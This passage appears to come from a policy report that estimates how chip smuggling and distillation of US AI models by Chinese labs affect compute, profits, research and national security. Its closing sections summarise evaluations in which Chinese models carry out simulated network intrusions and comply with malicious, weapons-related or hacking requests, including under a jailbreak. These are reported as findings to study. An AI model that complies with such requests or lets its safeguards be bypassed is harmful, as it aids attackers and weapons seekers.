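Black-market prices are less useful for estimating volume. An eight-chip H200 server sold for about $330,000, or 50 percent above Nvidia's price for China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies reportedly considering sourcing H200 chips from the black market*. But Chinese customs had tightened checks on H200s, so the premium partly reflects Beijing's restrictions. Low prices are also hard to interpret. In 2024 small Chinese cloud companies rented out eight A100s for about $6 an hour, against $10 in the United States, according to TweakTown's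 *China has 'renting services' for NVIDIA AI GPUs*. Smuggling may have helped keep that price down, but China had also bought almost 200,000 A100s lawfully before the controls.

### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

All these totals leave out chips that stay outside China while Chinese companies use them remotely. ChinaTalk estimates that this adds more compute than any other source:

| Source of China's compute | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
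|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Bought lawfully from foreign makers | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |

On these figures, smuggled chips make up 25 percent of the compute inside China, but 16 percent once rented compute is included. Using Epoch AI's higher smuggling estimate from the same table would raise the 16 percent to 22 percent.

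The rental figure is the least certain of the four. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives bounds of 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. A companion article in ChinaTalk also reached a total of 2.8 million by estimating how much compute China's AI industry needs for its workloads. That loosely supports the total but does not show how much of it is smuggled or rented.

Chinese labs can probably use rented chips for large-scale training. ChinaTalk doubts this because of the delay in sending data over long distances, but a training run can take place entirely inside one foreign data center. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers have found traces of Blackwell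 chips in Chinese models, but the traces don't show which country the chips were in.

Most of this renting was lawful until November 2026, so an analyst should leave it out of the diverted total for the period before then. It still affects the cost of diversion, because a lab that loses smuggled chips may be able to rent replacements.

### From chips to months of delay

Suppose diverted chips make up a share *s* of China's compute, and that compute grows by a factor *g* each year. Without the diverted chips, China would have only 1 − *s* of its present compute, and it would need this long to get back to where it is:

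Delay in months = 12 × ln(1 ÷ (1 − *s*)) ÷ ln *g*

If *s* is a third and compute doubles every year, the delay is 12 × ln(1.5) ÷ ln(2), or about seven months. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. China's own growth may be slower or faster, so it's worth trying more than one rate:

| Diverted share | Delay if compute doubles yearly | Delay at 2.5-fold growth |
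|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 months | 3 months |
| 25% | 5 months | 4 months |
| 33% | 7 months | 5 months |
| 57% | 15 months | 11 months |

These are delays in acquiring compute. The delay in building better models should be shorter, because training methods also improve. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as assumed in the distillation calculation, losing a third of the hardware delays progress by about two months. The true delay is likely to be longer, because researchers need compute to find better methods, but still shorter than seven months.

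The formula also assumes that nothing replaces the missing chips. If other sources filled half the hole, the seven months would shrink to about three. How much they could fill depends on the source:

- Rented compute was the easiest replacement through 2025. The remote-access rule now makes it harder to get, so the same loss of smuggled chips would hurt more in 2027.
- Lawful purchases depend on both governments. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since Washington agreed to allow them in December 2025. A more generous policy could fill the hole several times over. IFP, a think tank, estimated that the United States would gain 31 times as much AI compute as China in 2026 with no exports and no smuggling, but less than four times as much if it allowed sales of the B30A, a Blackwell chip for the Chinese market.
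- Chinese chips could fill little of it soon. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits its output, and higher demand won't fix that quickly.

The formula can understate the delay for a single lab because it uses a national average, and a lab may depend on diverted chips much more than the country does. A lab that got two-thirds of its compute this way would need 19 months to recover at the same rate of growth. According to Chinese financing filings cited by Grunewald, Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers inside China that are owned by a drone distributor, which acquired them from an offshoot of an online alcohol retailer. Moonshot disputes the filings, but if they are accurate, a leading Chinese lab relies on diverted chips to some extent.

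Slower growth also lengthens the delay. If China's compute grew by 50 percent a year, replacing a third of it would take a year. The diverted share may also change. Epoch AI's estimates imply that smugglers moved three times as much compute in 2025 as in 2024. If the diverted stock tripled over a year while the rest doubled, its share would rise from one-third to 43 percent, and the delay from seven months to almost ten.

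A reasonable estimate is that diversion has sped up China's leading models by one to seven months. The low end assumes that other sources would have replaced half the diverted compute and that effective compute grows tenfold a year. The high end assumes no replacement and no help from better methods. A lab that relies heavily on smuggled chips could fall outside this range.

### Training models and serving customers

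A developer can use a diverted chip to train its next model or to answer customers' requests with the current one. Training helps the developer release a better model sooner, so the loss to American developers comes later and depends on the delay just calculated. Chips used to serve customers cause losses immediately, because they determine how many people a Chinese company can serve and how little it can charge. American developers lose these sales only while the company has the chips.

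Losses from serving models also depend on where the customers are. Anthropic loses few sales when a chip serves users in China, where the company doesn't sell commercial access, but it might lose a sale directly when the same chip serves a business in Germany or India.

CNAS estimated that smuggled chips supplied about 10 percent of the training compute that China acquired in 2024 and about 6 percent of its capacity for serving models. Both shares are well below a third, partly because China could still buy Nvidia's H20 that year and smugglers moved much less than in 2025. The H20 also helps explain why the serving share is lower. It has only about 15 percent of the arithmetic power of an H200 but very fast memory, which makes it good at serving models and poor at training them. H100-equivalents measure arithmetic alone, so they understate how many customers China can serve with chips like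 the H20.

In practice, training and serving customers overlap. A lab can move chips from serving customers to training overnight, and a model going through reinforcement learning generates answers much as it would for a customer. An analyst will usually have to assume how computing power is split between the two uses and test how much the result changes with a different split.

### Who loses when a chip goes to the wrong buyer

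Nvidia and the server maker were paid for the diverted chips, so they did not lose money on the sale. At $17,000 per H100-equivalent, the 660,000 in Epoch AI's median estimate brought in about $11 billion. Reporting that revenue as the cost of smuggling would be a serious mistake. Middlemen took the markup, and the losses fall mainly on American developers that face stronger rivals and on the public, through security risks.

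In a shortage, the costs also fall on other chip buyers. Adamson, Khan and colleagues point out in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China* that when global demand exceeds manufacturing capacity, selling chips to China leaves fewer for customers in the United States and elsewhere. They were writing about lawful sales, but the same applies to smuggled chips. Epoch AI wrote in November 2026 that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply.

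A buyer who misses out on a chip still has the money, so the loss is the chip's value to that buyer minus its price. If the displaced buyers valued the chips at 20 percent more than their price, they would have lost about $2.2 billion over 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI finds that about 72 percent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022. If the same share of these buyers were American, the US loss would be about $1.6 billion.

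The 20 percent is an assumption, and the right number depends on how sellers ration scarce chips. If they raise prices until demand matches supply, the buyers who drop out are those who valued the chips at barely more than the old price, so they lose little. The remaining buyers pay more, but for American buyers that is mostly a transfer to Nvidia. If sellers keep prices down and make customers wait, a buyer with a very valuable use may miss out, and the loss per chip could be well over 20 percent. Most of those buyers eventually get their chips, though, so a company that waits three months loses three months' use of a chip that should last for years.

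## Estimating lost profits and lost research investment

US officials have estimated that unauthorized distillation costs Silicon Valley labs billions of dollars in annual profit. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) first reported the estimate on April 6. The Star's reprint, *US tech giants unite to combat model copying in China*, attributes it to one anonymous person familiar with the findings. By July, secondhand accounts of Bloomberg's reporting gave a higher figure, up to $6 billion a year. Their source is probably a Bloomberg article of July 13, whose title and date appear in *Washington Is Looking to Keep China From Training Its AI* (2026), a notice from Georgetown University's research center CSET.

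The officials' method is unknown. It isn't clear which developers the estimate covers, whether it includes price cuts as well as lost customers, or what the officials assumed Chinese labs would have achieved without copying. The $6 billion might be a revision of the April estimate or the top of the same range.

*US weighs new restrictions on AI model copying by Chinese firms* repeats the estimate as a cost of billions of dollars annually but omits the word "profit", so a reader could mistake it for lost revenue. If half of each sale is profit, $6 billion in lost revenue is only $3 billion in lost profit. The estimate also covers only the developers' losses and leaves out what American users gained.

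### An estimate from displaced sales and lower prices

Cheap rivals reduce a developer's profit by taking some of its customers and by forcing it to charge the others less. An analyst can estimate distillation's share of that loss as:

Lost profit = *S* × *a* × [*d* × *m* + (1 − *d*) × *p*]

*S* is what American developers would sell each year without Chinese competition, and *d* is the share of those sales that Chinese rivals displace. *m* is the profit margin on a sale, *p* is the price cut that remaining customers get because of the rivals, and *a* is the share of the rivals' effect due to distillation.

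The inputs below are illustrative. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report covered by Fortune, so $100 billion is a plausible round number for all American frontier developers. Suppose rivals displace 8 percent of that, the margin is 50 percent, the price cut is 3 percent, and distillation accounts for 30 percent of the effect:

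- Displaced sales come to $8 billion, of which $2.4 billion is due to distillation. At a 50 percent margin, the developers lose $1.2 billion in profit.
- A 3 percent price cut on the other $92 billion costs $2.76 billion, of which $0.83 billion is due to distillation. All of this is lost profit, since serving those customers costs as much as before.

The developers therefore lose about $2.0 billion a year. This loss is proportional to sales, so it would be $3.0 billion if sales were $150 billion.

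The margin is the price minus the cost of serving the customer. A developer's overall profit is the wrong measure because it also subtracts research costs, which stay the same when a customer leaves. According to The Next Web, OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, but losing a customer would still make it worse off. Fifty percent may be too high while chips are scarce, because a developer without enough chips for all its customers can use the freed capacity to serve someone else and so loses very little.

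The national loss is smaller than the developers' loss. If 40 percent of customers are abroad, $0.33 billion of the price cuts goes to foreign customers and is a loss to the United States. The other $0.50 billion is a transfer from developers to American users.

American buyers who switch to a Chinese model also gain. On the same 60–40 split, they account for $1.44 billion of the $2.4 billion in displaced sales. If the Chinese model costs 70 percent less, they save $1.01 billion, but some of them give up quality. Their net gain ranges from almost nothing, for a buyer who barely prefers to switch, to the whole saving, for one who notices no difference in quality. If buyers are spread evenly across that range, their net gains add up to half the saving, or $0.50 billion.

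| Effect on the United States | $ billion a year |
|---|---|
| Profit lost on displaced sales | 1.20 |
| Price cuts for foreign customers | 0.33 |
| Gains to American buyers who switch | −0.50 |
| Net loss | 1.03 |

If the Chinese model were just as good, the net loss would be only $0.52 billion. It would be lower still after counting the gains to Americans who could never afford the original model and to American cloud companies that host the Chinese one. These figures leave out effects on future research and security.

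### What it would take to lose $6 billion

The same formula can test the official figure. Changing one input at a time, the developers would lose $6 billion a year if:

| Input | Value in the example | Value needed |
|---|---|---|
| Annual sales | $100 billion | $296 billion |
| Share of sales displaced | 8% | 36% |
| Price cut for remaining customers | 3% | 17% |
| Share due to distillation | 30% | 89% |

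Raising the margin alone isn't enough, since even a 100 percent margin gives a loss of only $3.2 billion. But several smaller changes can be enough when combined. For example, the loss is $5.9 billion if rivals displace 15 percent of sales and force a 5 percent price cut, and distillation accounts for half of the effect.

So $6 billion is possible, but only if distillation explains a large part of Chinese labs' success. Toner (2026) testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee that distillation helps these labs but is far from the only factor. American developers probably sold less in July than in November, which makes the official figure a little harder to reach.

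The 30 percent is the share of American sales lost to Chinese models that is due to distillation. Without distillation, those models would still exist, but they would be somewhat worse or arrive somewhat later. If they then displaced 5.6 percent of American sales instead of 8 percent, distillation would be responsible for the 2.4-point difference, which is 30 percent of the 8 percent. An analyst who thinks that copying saves Chinese labs no time should set this share at or near zero.

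### How much business Chinese models have taken

The best public data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where more than 15 million developers and businesses can use many companies' models through one account. In the week ending November 22, 2026, Chinese models processed 111 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, or 53 percent, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). They had led for 30 weeks in a row.

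Token counts exaggerate how much business American developers have lost, because Chinese models are cheap and much of the traffic comes from AI agents, which often resend the same instructions and files at every step of a task. According to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), agents sent 79 percent of the platform's tokens in November, up from 19 percent in December 2025. But they accounted for only 54 percent of spending, according to a Chinese news site's summary of the report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026).

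Spending is a better measure, and it has also moved quickly. 凤凰网科技's *美媒：开发者转向中国开放模型，OpenAI和Anthropic面临分流压力* (2026), which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report, reports that Moonshot, Z.AI and DeepSeek together took 34 percent of spending on coding models through OpenRouter in the week of November 9, compared with about 4 percent in early December 2025.

But OpenRouter is a small part of the market, and its users are unusually ready to switch. It processed 250 trillion tokens in the last full week of November, and the average price was $0.14 per million paid tokens, so its customers were spending at most $35 million a week. That is $1.8 billion a year, less than 2 percent of the $100 billion in the example. If Chinese models took a third of that spending, they would earn about $0.6 billion. The same customers might have paid American developers several times as much for the same work,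 but Chinese labs would still need large sales elsewhere to displace $8 billion. They also sell through their own services and other platforms, and some customers run the open-weight models themselves. Nobody has published a total, so 8 percent remains a guess.

The growth in use also suggests that many of these tokens are not lost American sales. Between early January and late November, the number of paid tokens on OpenRouter rose 52-fold while spending rose 8.4-fold, so the average price fell from $0.88 to $0.14. Some of the people who found new uses for AI at the lower price would not have paid the higher one.

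That 84 percent fall in the average price over eleven months does not measure *p*. According to OpenRouter's breakdown, reported by 凤凰网科技, a third of the fall came from reusing stored inputs, which cost less to process again, and 16 percent from a shift toward input tokens, which are cheaper than output tokens. Another 28 percent came from customers switching to cheaper open-weight models. Those switches count as displaced sales to the extent that the customers left American developers, so also treating them as a price cut would count the same loss twice.

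There is some direct evidence that competition has pushed American prices down. OpenAI and Anthropic have launched cheaper, less capable products, though the Wall Street Journal found that these had not stopped customers from moving to open models. Chinese labs are only part of that competition, since Amazon's open-weight model Ergo has also attracted some use and American developers compete with each other. A 3 percent price cut due to Chinese rivals alone seems modest, but no published study has isolated their effect on prices.

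The developers' records could replace much of this guesswork. Suppose a Chinese lab releases a cheap coding model, and over the next three months an American developer's coding customers cut their spending by 10 percent while its other customers cut theirs by 2 percent. If spending in the two groups had followed similar trends before the release, the new model displaced about 8 percent of coding sales. Repeating the comparison after each release would show whether models from labs that copied heavily take more business than other Chinese models of similar quality and price.

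### What a month of lead is worth

The estimates that give the effects of distillation and diversion in months require a different calculation. A developer charges the most for a model before a cheap rival matches it, so its loss depends on how much sooner the rival catches up.

Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser quoted by Willison (2026), says that developers recoup a significant part of a model's cost in the few months after its release, before competitors appear and margins shrink. Ball was arguing against government delays to new releases, which remove the start of this period. Distillation instead ends the period early, when the developer is probably earning less from the model, so a month lost to distillation should reduce profits somewhat less than a month lost to government delay.

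The annual value of one month of lead is:

Monthly profit that depends on the lead × share lost when a rival catches up × new models per year

On $100 billion in annual sales and a 50 percent margin, American developers earn about $4.2 billion a month before research costs. If half of that comes from customers who need the best model available, and a fifth of that half disappears when a rival matches that model, each month of lead is worth about $0.42 billion per model. With two major releases a year, that comes to $0.83 billion a year.

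The developers lose about $1.7 billion a year if distillation brings Chinese labs two months closer to them, and nothing if it saves the labs no time.

A six-month gain from distillation costs an American developer less than three times as much as a two-month gain. Chinese models now trail by about three months, so if distillation saves them six months, they would trail by nine without it. But the American developer replaces its model after six months, so it loses three months without a rival per model, worth $2.5 billion a year. The true figure is probably higher, since customers may pay more for a model nine months ahead than for one six months ahead. If all six months were worth the same, the loss would be $5.0 billion a year. A developer that releases new models faster has less to lose, because its old model matters less by the time a rival catches up.

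The $1.7 billion estimate is close to the $2.0 billion estimate from displaced sales and lower prices, but this is weak confirmation because both assume the same sales and margin. They also measure the same loss, so adding them together would count it twice.

### Chips that serve customers

A simple way to estimate the loss from diverted chips that serve customers is to multiply the sales that rivals displace by the share of the rivals' serving capacity that comes from those chips. CNAS put that share at about 6 percent for 2024. If losing the chips would cut the rivals' sales in proportion, the chips account for $0.48 billion of the $8 billion in displaced sales in the example, and $0.24 billion in lost profit.

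Smuggling has grown since then. ChinaTalk puts diverted chips at 25 percent of all compute inside China. If they supplied the same share of serving capacity, the lost profit would be $1.0 billion.

But sales may not fall in proportion. A Chinese company short of chips could limit use at home and keep serving customers in Germany or India. Many customers outside China also run Chinese open-weight models on American cloud platforms or their own hardware, and those sales don't depend on smuggled chips. So the loss is probably nearer the low end, unless the company relies on smuggled chips much more than the average Chinese firm.

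The $0.24 billion also overlaps with the $1.2 billion due to distillation, because some sales are lost only when both a distilled model and a diverted chip are available. When a lab uses diverted chips for training, the loss follows from the value of a month's lead, with the same limit on how many months matter.

### How copying affects the next model

Copying can also reduce the profit that a developer expects from its next model, which weakens the incentive to build it. Suppose a research project costs $1 billion and is expected to earn $1.2 billion. Losing 10 percent of the earnings to copying leaves $1.08 billion, so the project is still worth doing, but losing 25 percent leaves only $0.9 billion, so the developer cancels it. The damage therefore depends on how many projects are expected to earn only slightly more than they cost. In the sales example, distillation takes $2.0 billion of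 $50 billion, or 4 percent, so it would stop only projects whose expected earnings exceed their costs by less than about 4 percent.

Copying has rarely been free in other industries. In *Imitation Costs and Patents* (1981), Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner studied 48 new products in chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery. On average, imitating a product cost about 65 percent as much as developing it and took about 70 percent as long. Competitors copied around 60 percent of the successful patented products within four years. Even so, companies outside the drug industry said they would have introduced more than three-quarters of their patented products without patent protection.

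Mansfield and colleagues counted everything an imitator spends to bring its product to market, which for a Chinese lab includes chips, staff, reinforcement learning and failed experiments. An analyst who counts only the few million dollars that the copied tokens cost will therefore understate the cost of imitation. Nobody has published the ratio of imitation cost to innovation cost for a frontier model, but Chinese companies' budgets suggest that it isn't tiny. Chan's testimony to the House select committee on China cites Alibaba's plan to spend $53 billion on AI over three years, compared with about $80 billion by Microsoft in 2025 alone. Much of that money pays for data centers that serve customers, so these budgets are only a rough guide to the cost of imitation.

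Competition can also make companies innovate more. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, in *Competition and Innovation* (2005), compared patents and profit margins at British companies from 1973 to 1994. They found that innovation followed an inverted U, rising as competition increased from a low level and falling when competition became very intense. They argue that companies with similar technology innovate to escape a price war, while a company far behind has little reason to catch up if competition will take away the profit. Frontier AI looks more like the first case, since several American developers have similar technology and the best Chinese labs are a few months behind.

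But the comparison is weaker because copying can reduce the reward for getting ahead, while tougher price competition can increase it. Suppose a developer earns $10 billion when its model is level with its rivals' and $30 billion when it is ahead, so getting ahead is worth $20 billion. Tougher price competition might reduce its earnings when level to $4 billion, which raises the reward to $26 billion. Faster copying shortens the time the developer spends ahead. If that reduces its earnings when ahead to $18 billion, the reward falls to $8 billion.

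In *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (2001), Aghion, Harris and colleagues used a theoretical model to show that a little imitation almost always speeds up growth, because it keeps rivals close enough to compete, but too much slows it. The model doesn't show whether AI has too much imitation, but it is a good reason not to assume that less copying always means more research.

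### Putting a value on lost research

The size and even the direction of the effect on research therefore have to be assumptions for now. Suppose American developers spend $40 billion a year on research, and each dollar produces $2 of value for Americans that the estimate of lost profit has not already counted. Each dollar cut is then a net loss of $1. Three possible responses to a 4 percent fall in profit give:

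| Response | Lost innovation, *I* ($ billion) | National loss before security costs ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Research falls 4% | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| No change | 0 | 1.0 |
| Research rises 2% to stay ahead | −0.8 | 0.2 |

These estimates depend more on how much research spending responds to lost profits than on most details of displaced sales. They depend just as much on the assumption that a dollar of research is worth $2 to other Americans. If it is worth $5, the first row's loss of innovation rises to $6.4 billion.

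The value to others is probably high. Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that between 1948 and 2001, innovators kept only about 2.2 percent of the total value of their innovations, and most of the rest went to consumers. This suggests that it is normal for developers to lose part of their profit to imitators, and that if developers cancel useful research, society could lose far more than they do.

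Nordhaus's 0.022 is the ratio of innovators' profits above a normal return to the value of innovation. Research spending is a different quantity, so it would be wrong to value each lost dollar of research at $45 (1 divided by 0.022). The ratio is also an average that includes the most valuable inventions of half a century, while copying stops the projects that developers found least attractive. Some of those projects would only have duplicated another lab's work.

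The money and people that AI research loses also go to other work. West (2026), in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, argues that the rush of capital into AI may harm future innovation by leaving less for other industries. If so, gains in those industries offset part of the loss to AI research, and *I* should be smaller.

But lost sales can weaken future research even when the developer's budget stays the same. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission argues in *Two Loops* (2026) that cheap open models help China put AI into factories, logistics and robots, which produce real-world data that American developers can't easily replicate. The commission is describing China's whole open-model strategy, so this estimate should include only the part of this effect that distillation makes possible.

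### Whether copying threatens the developers' survival

Some accounts go further and treat cheap copies as a threat to the whole business of building frontier models. Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models* cites Epoch AI data showing that OpenAI and Anthropic have spent $18 billion on research compute since 2024, and notes that they have to earn it back while competing with copiers that can charge less. *AI could end up too cheap to control* (2026) describes three Chinese models, released over about two months, that were nearly as powerful as the American ones and much cheaper. It suggests that frontier AI could become a low-margin business.

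For margins to fall from 50 to 30 percent with costs unchanged, prices would have to fall by 29 percent. This would cost developers $26 billion a year on the $92 billion of sales they keep, and distillation's 30 percent share of that loss would be $7.9 billion. Losses that large could plausibly force cuts in research.

Actual investment shows no sign of this so far. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $130.65 billion on data centers in the first quarter of 2026, 71 percent more than a year earlier, and expected to spend about $700 billion over the year, according to West. In July, investors valued OpenAI and Anthropic at nearly $1 trillion each. The spending and the valuations both came more than a year after the distillation campaigns began.

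The large numbers make this evidence look stronger than it is. Cloud companies profit from running anyone's models, including Chinese ones, so their spending doesn't prove that developing a frontier model is still profitable. OpenAI's revenue was also roughly unchanged over the two months to the end of November, which is consistent with customers leaving for cheaper models. But OpenAI lost more in one quarter than distillation would cost the whole industry in five years under the example's assumptions. Its survival depends much more on its own spending and on whether investors keep financing it than on distillation.

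Many American companies benefit from the Chinese models that OpenAI and Anthropic fear. The coding tool Cursor built a product on Moonshot's open model, according to PBS News' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026). Hsiao's *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (2026) reports that other prominent American developers have done the same. According to Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026), a group of US startups urged the White House not to restrict Chinese models, and Nvidia's chief executive argued that these models bring AI to more people and businesses. Both have an interest in the outcome, since the startups want cheap models and Nvidia sells the chips that run them.

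The White House seems to accept part of this argument. *White House draws new AI line on China* (Axios, 2026) reports that the administration wants to preserve open AI development while punishing covert distillation. An estimate also has to separate the benefits of open models from the benefits of distillation. Chinese labs would still release open-weight models if they stopped distilling, so companies like Cursor would keep most of the benefits. If distillation makes those models two months more advanced, American users would lose only the value of those two months.

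## Estimating losses to national security and public safety

Security losses, the *S* in the formula for national loss, have no market price, because nobody can buy a slightly lower chance of a blackout or a war. An analyst therefore has to estimate how much copying or diversion raises the chance of a harm and how much that harm would cost.

The cost of a disaster is usually the easier part to estimate. US policy analysis has a standard dollar value even for deaths. The Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $13.7 million in 2024, based largely on the extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs. At that value, a disaster that killed 7,300 people would cost about $100 billion, not counting property damage.

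The chance of harm is harder to estimate because it depends on a chain of events. If a harm requires four steps, and each has an even chance of following from the one before, the harm has about a 6 percent chance of happening. A harm can therefore be unlikely even when each step leading to it seems plausible.

The chain differs for military use by a rival state, for cyberattacks, and for misuse of models that lack safeguards. These categories overlap. For example, a criminal who uses a model without safeguards to hack a hospital fits the last two. The simplest way to avoid double counting is to classify all hacking as cyberattacks and limit the misuse category to other misuse, such as help with biological weapons.

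### Military and intelligence use

The argument that copying and diversion strengthen China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), has five steps:

1. A Chinese lab uses copied data or diverted chips to build a better model, or the PLA gets the chips itself.
2. The PLA orders a system that uses the model or the chips.
3. The system works, and units adopt it.
4. It gives them an advantage that an older model or a Chinese chip would not have given.
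5. The United States pays for that advantage through losses in a conflict, weaker deterrence or extra defense spending.

Most of the public evidence concerns what the PLA has tried to buy. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, Georgetown CSET, 2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The PLA wanted AI for every domain of warfare, including tools to select targets, find American ships and submarines, jam satellite signals and make deepfakes. One request was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once. Most of the requests had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system, so many were probably experiments.

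In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick, two of the same researchers, looked at later requests. A unit in Anhui Province wanted a cyber training range with "intelligent attack" functions that worked with DeepSeek's models. A PLA laboratory asked for 16 H100s to run DeepSeek and Alibaba models for research on electromagnetic and infrared signatures. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for advanced American chips but could not assess how much the PLA uses them.

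*DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), written for the think tank Jamestown Foundation, found dozens of PLA procurement documents for tools based on DeepSeek's models, all from a six-month period. Cheung had analyzed several hundred tenders, according to The Jerusalem Post (2025). Taiwan News (2025) reports that Reuters counted only about a dozen tenders in 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek. The PLA's platform posts around 25,000 notices a day, so by either count DeepSeek accounts for a tiny share.

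A procurement notice shows what a unit publicly asked for, but not whether a supplier delivered it, whether it worked or whether soldiers used it. Probasco and colleagues make this point about their own data, and Cheung and Lau call the PLA's adoption of DeepSeek "nascent". Some PLA researchers complain that R1 is too large for small drones and that the more compact V3 sometimes assigns targets too aggressively. The notices can also understate military use, because the PLA doesn't publish its classified orders.

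The notices are even weaker evidence of what copying contributed. The 9,000 requests date from 2023 and 2024, and US agencies date the organized distillation campaigns from late 2024. The requests therefore show that the PLA wants AI, which it would want without distillation. Evidence of later use varies by lab. SCSP finds documented state use of, or research on, models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, but only indirect ties for MiniMax and Moonshot. DeepSeek appears most often in the PLA's requests but made the fewest exchanges with Claude of the four labs. The case that copying contributed to state use is stronger for Alibaba, which made the most exchanges.

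The evidence of military demand is better for chips. WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) analyzes more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025, of which over 540 name a specific chip. Nvidia's A100, which the United States barred from export to China in October 2022, appears in 177 records, and the H100 appears in 58. The largest contract, worth about $55 million, was for a computing cluster at a military university that had been on the Entity List since 2015. WireScreen concludes that controls caused failed tenders and shortages but did not cut off the PLA's supply.

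Nvidia replied that advanced AI systems usually need at least 100,000 chips, far more than these documents mention, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post-Washington export controls*. That is a good argument against the idea that the PLA trains its own frontier models, but a unit can run an existing model on 16 chips. Orders that small are also the hardest to stop, so an enforcement program that halved large-scale smuggling might slow Chinese labs considerably and still leave a determined military buyer with all the chips it wanted.

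The PLA also has substitutes. Shanxi 100 Trust, which won one of the PLA's largest DeepSeek-related contracts, builds mainly on Huawei processors. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that China could field a new AI capability within weeks. That is possible for software such as a hacking tool, but if a typical prototype takes three to six months to deliver, getting the underlying model two months later would be a fairly modest delay.

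Many of the PLA's requests are for surveillance tools, including face and gait recognition and tools for searching phones. Anthropic also warns of automated repression. People in China would bear most of that harm, so an estimate of global losses should include it, but an estimate of US losses should not.

### Cyberattacks

Attackers can obtain a hacking model more directly, since an intelligence service or a criminal group can download an open-weight one. Losses from their attacks count as a cost of weak enforcement only if copied data or diverted chips made the model better at hacking, and if the attackers did more damage with it than they could have with the next-best tool.

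In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested how well Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese model, can hack (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The testers also set 41 tasks based on flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine, where the most serious outcome was for a model to run code of its own choosing. K3 never managed this, while the best models did so on about 20 tasks.

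The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the model's shortfall in hacking. One plausible reason is that American developers block many hacking requests, so anyone distilling their models collects few good examples. If so, distillation improves a model's hacking less than its ordinary coding.

K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did much better. In December, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that it matched Anthropic's June model on three new simulated networks with stronger defenses, although neither model completed the institute's hardest one. Cost would deter few criminals, since each successful attack cost about $42 to run, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026).

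These results are good evidence that a capable hacking model is now available to anyone. They don't show that copying made it capable, since Moonshot had also given the model much more training. They also don't show how it would perform against a well-defended company, because the network used to test K3 had no active defenders and was intentionally built with a route for an attacker.

CNAS warns that better Chinese models will make intrusions by groups such as Volt Typhoon, which hid inside US critical infrastructure, faster and harder to detect. The forecast is reasonable, but Volt Typhoon got in without these models, so the relevant loss is the additional damage that such groups can do with them.

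Copying probably does the most cyber damage by shortening the time defenders have to prepare. UK AISI treats the lag of open-weight models, which it estimated in July at four to seven months, as advance notice of what attackers will soon be able to do. Defenders can use that time to fix bugs. Anthropic says Firefox's developers, using Claude Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If distillation gives defenders two fewer months for such work, some bugs they would have fixed will still be there when attackers get an equally good model.

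Defenders also use open-weight models, so an estimate of losses that counts only attackers' use will be too high. Wei (2026), in *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*, argues that closed models aren't inherently safer, citing an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. This is an opinion article about one incident, so it doesn't show whether attackers or defenders gain more.

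### Do copied models lack safeguards?

A common argument against distillation is that it copies a model's abilities without its safeguards. Published tests show that Chinese models refuse fewer dangerous requests than American models do. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a phrasing meant to get around safeguards), compared with 8 percent for American reference models. Anthropic cites an independent test in which Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused far fewer requests about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons than American models did. UK AISI reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the institute's hacking tasks.

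CAISI (2026) found that Z.AI's GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models but might resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models. CAISI adds that users who run an open-weight model themselves can bypass even strong safeguards.

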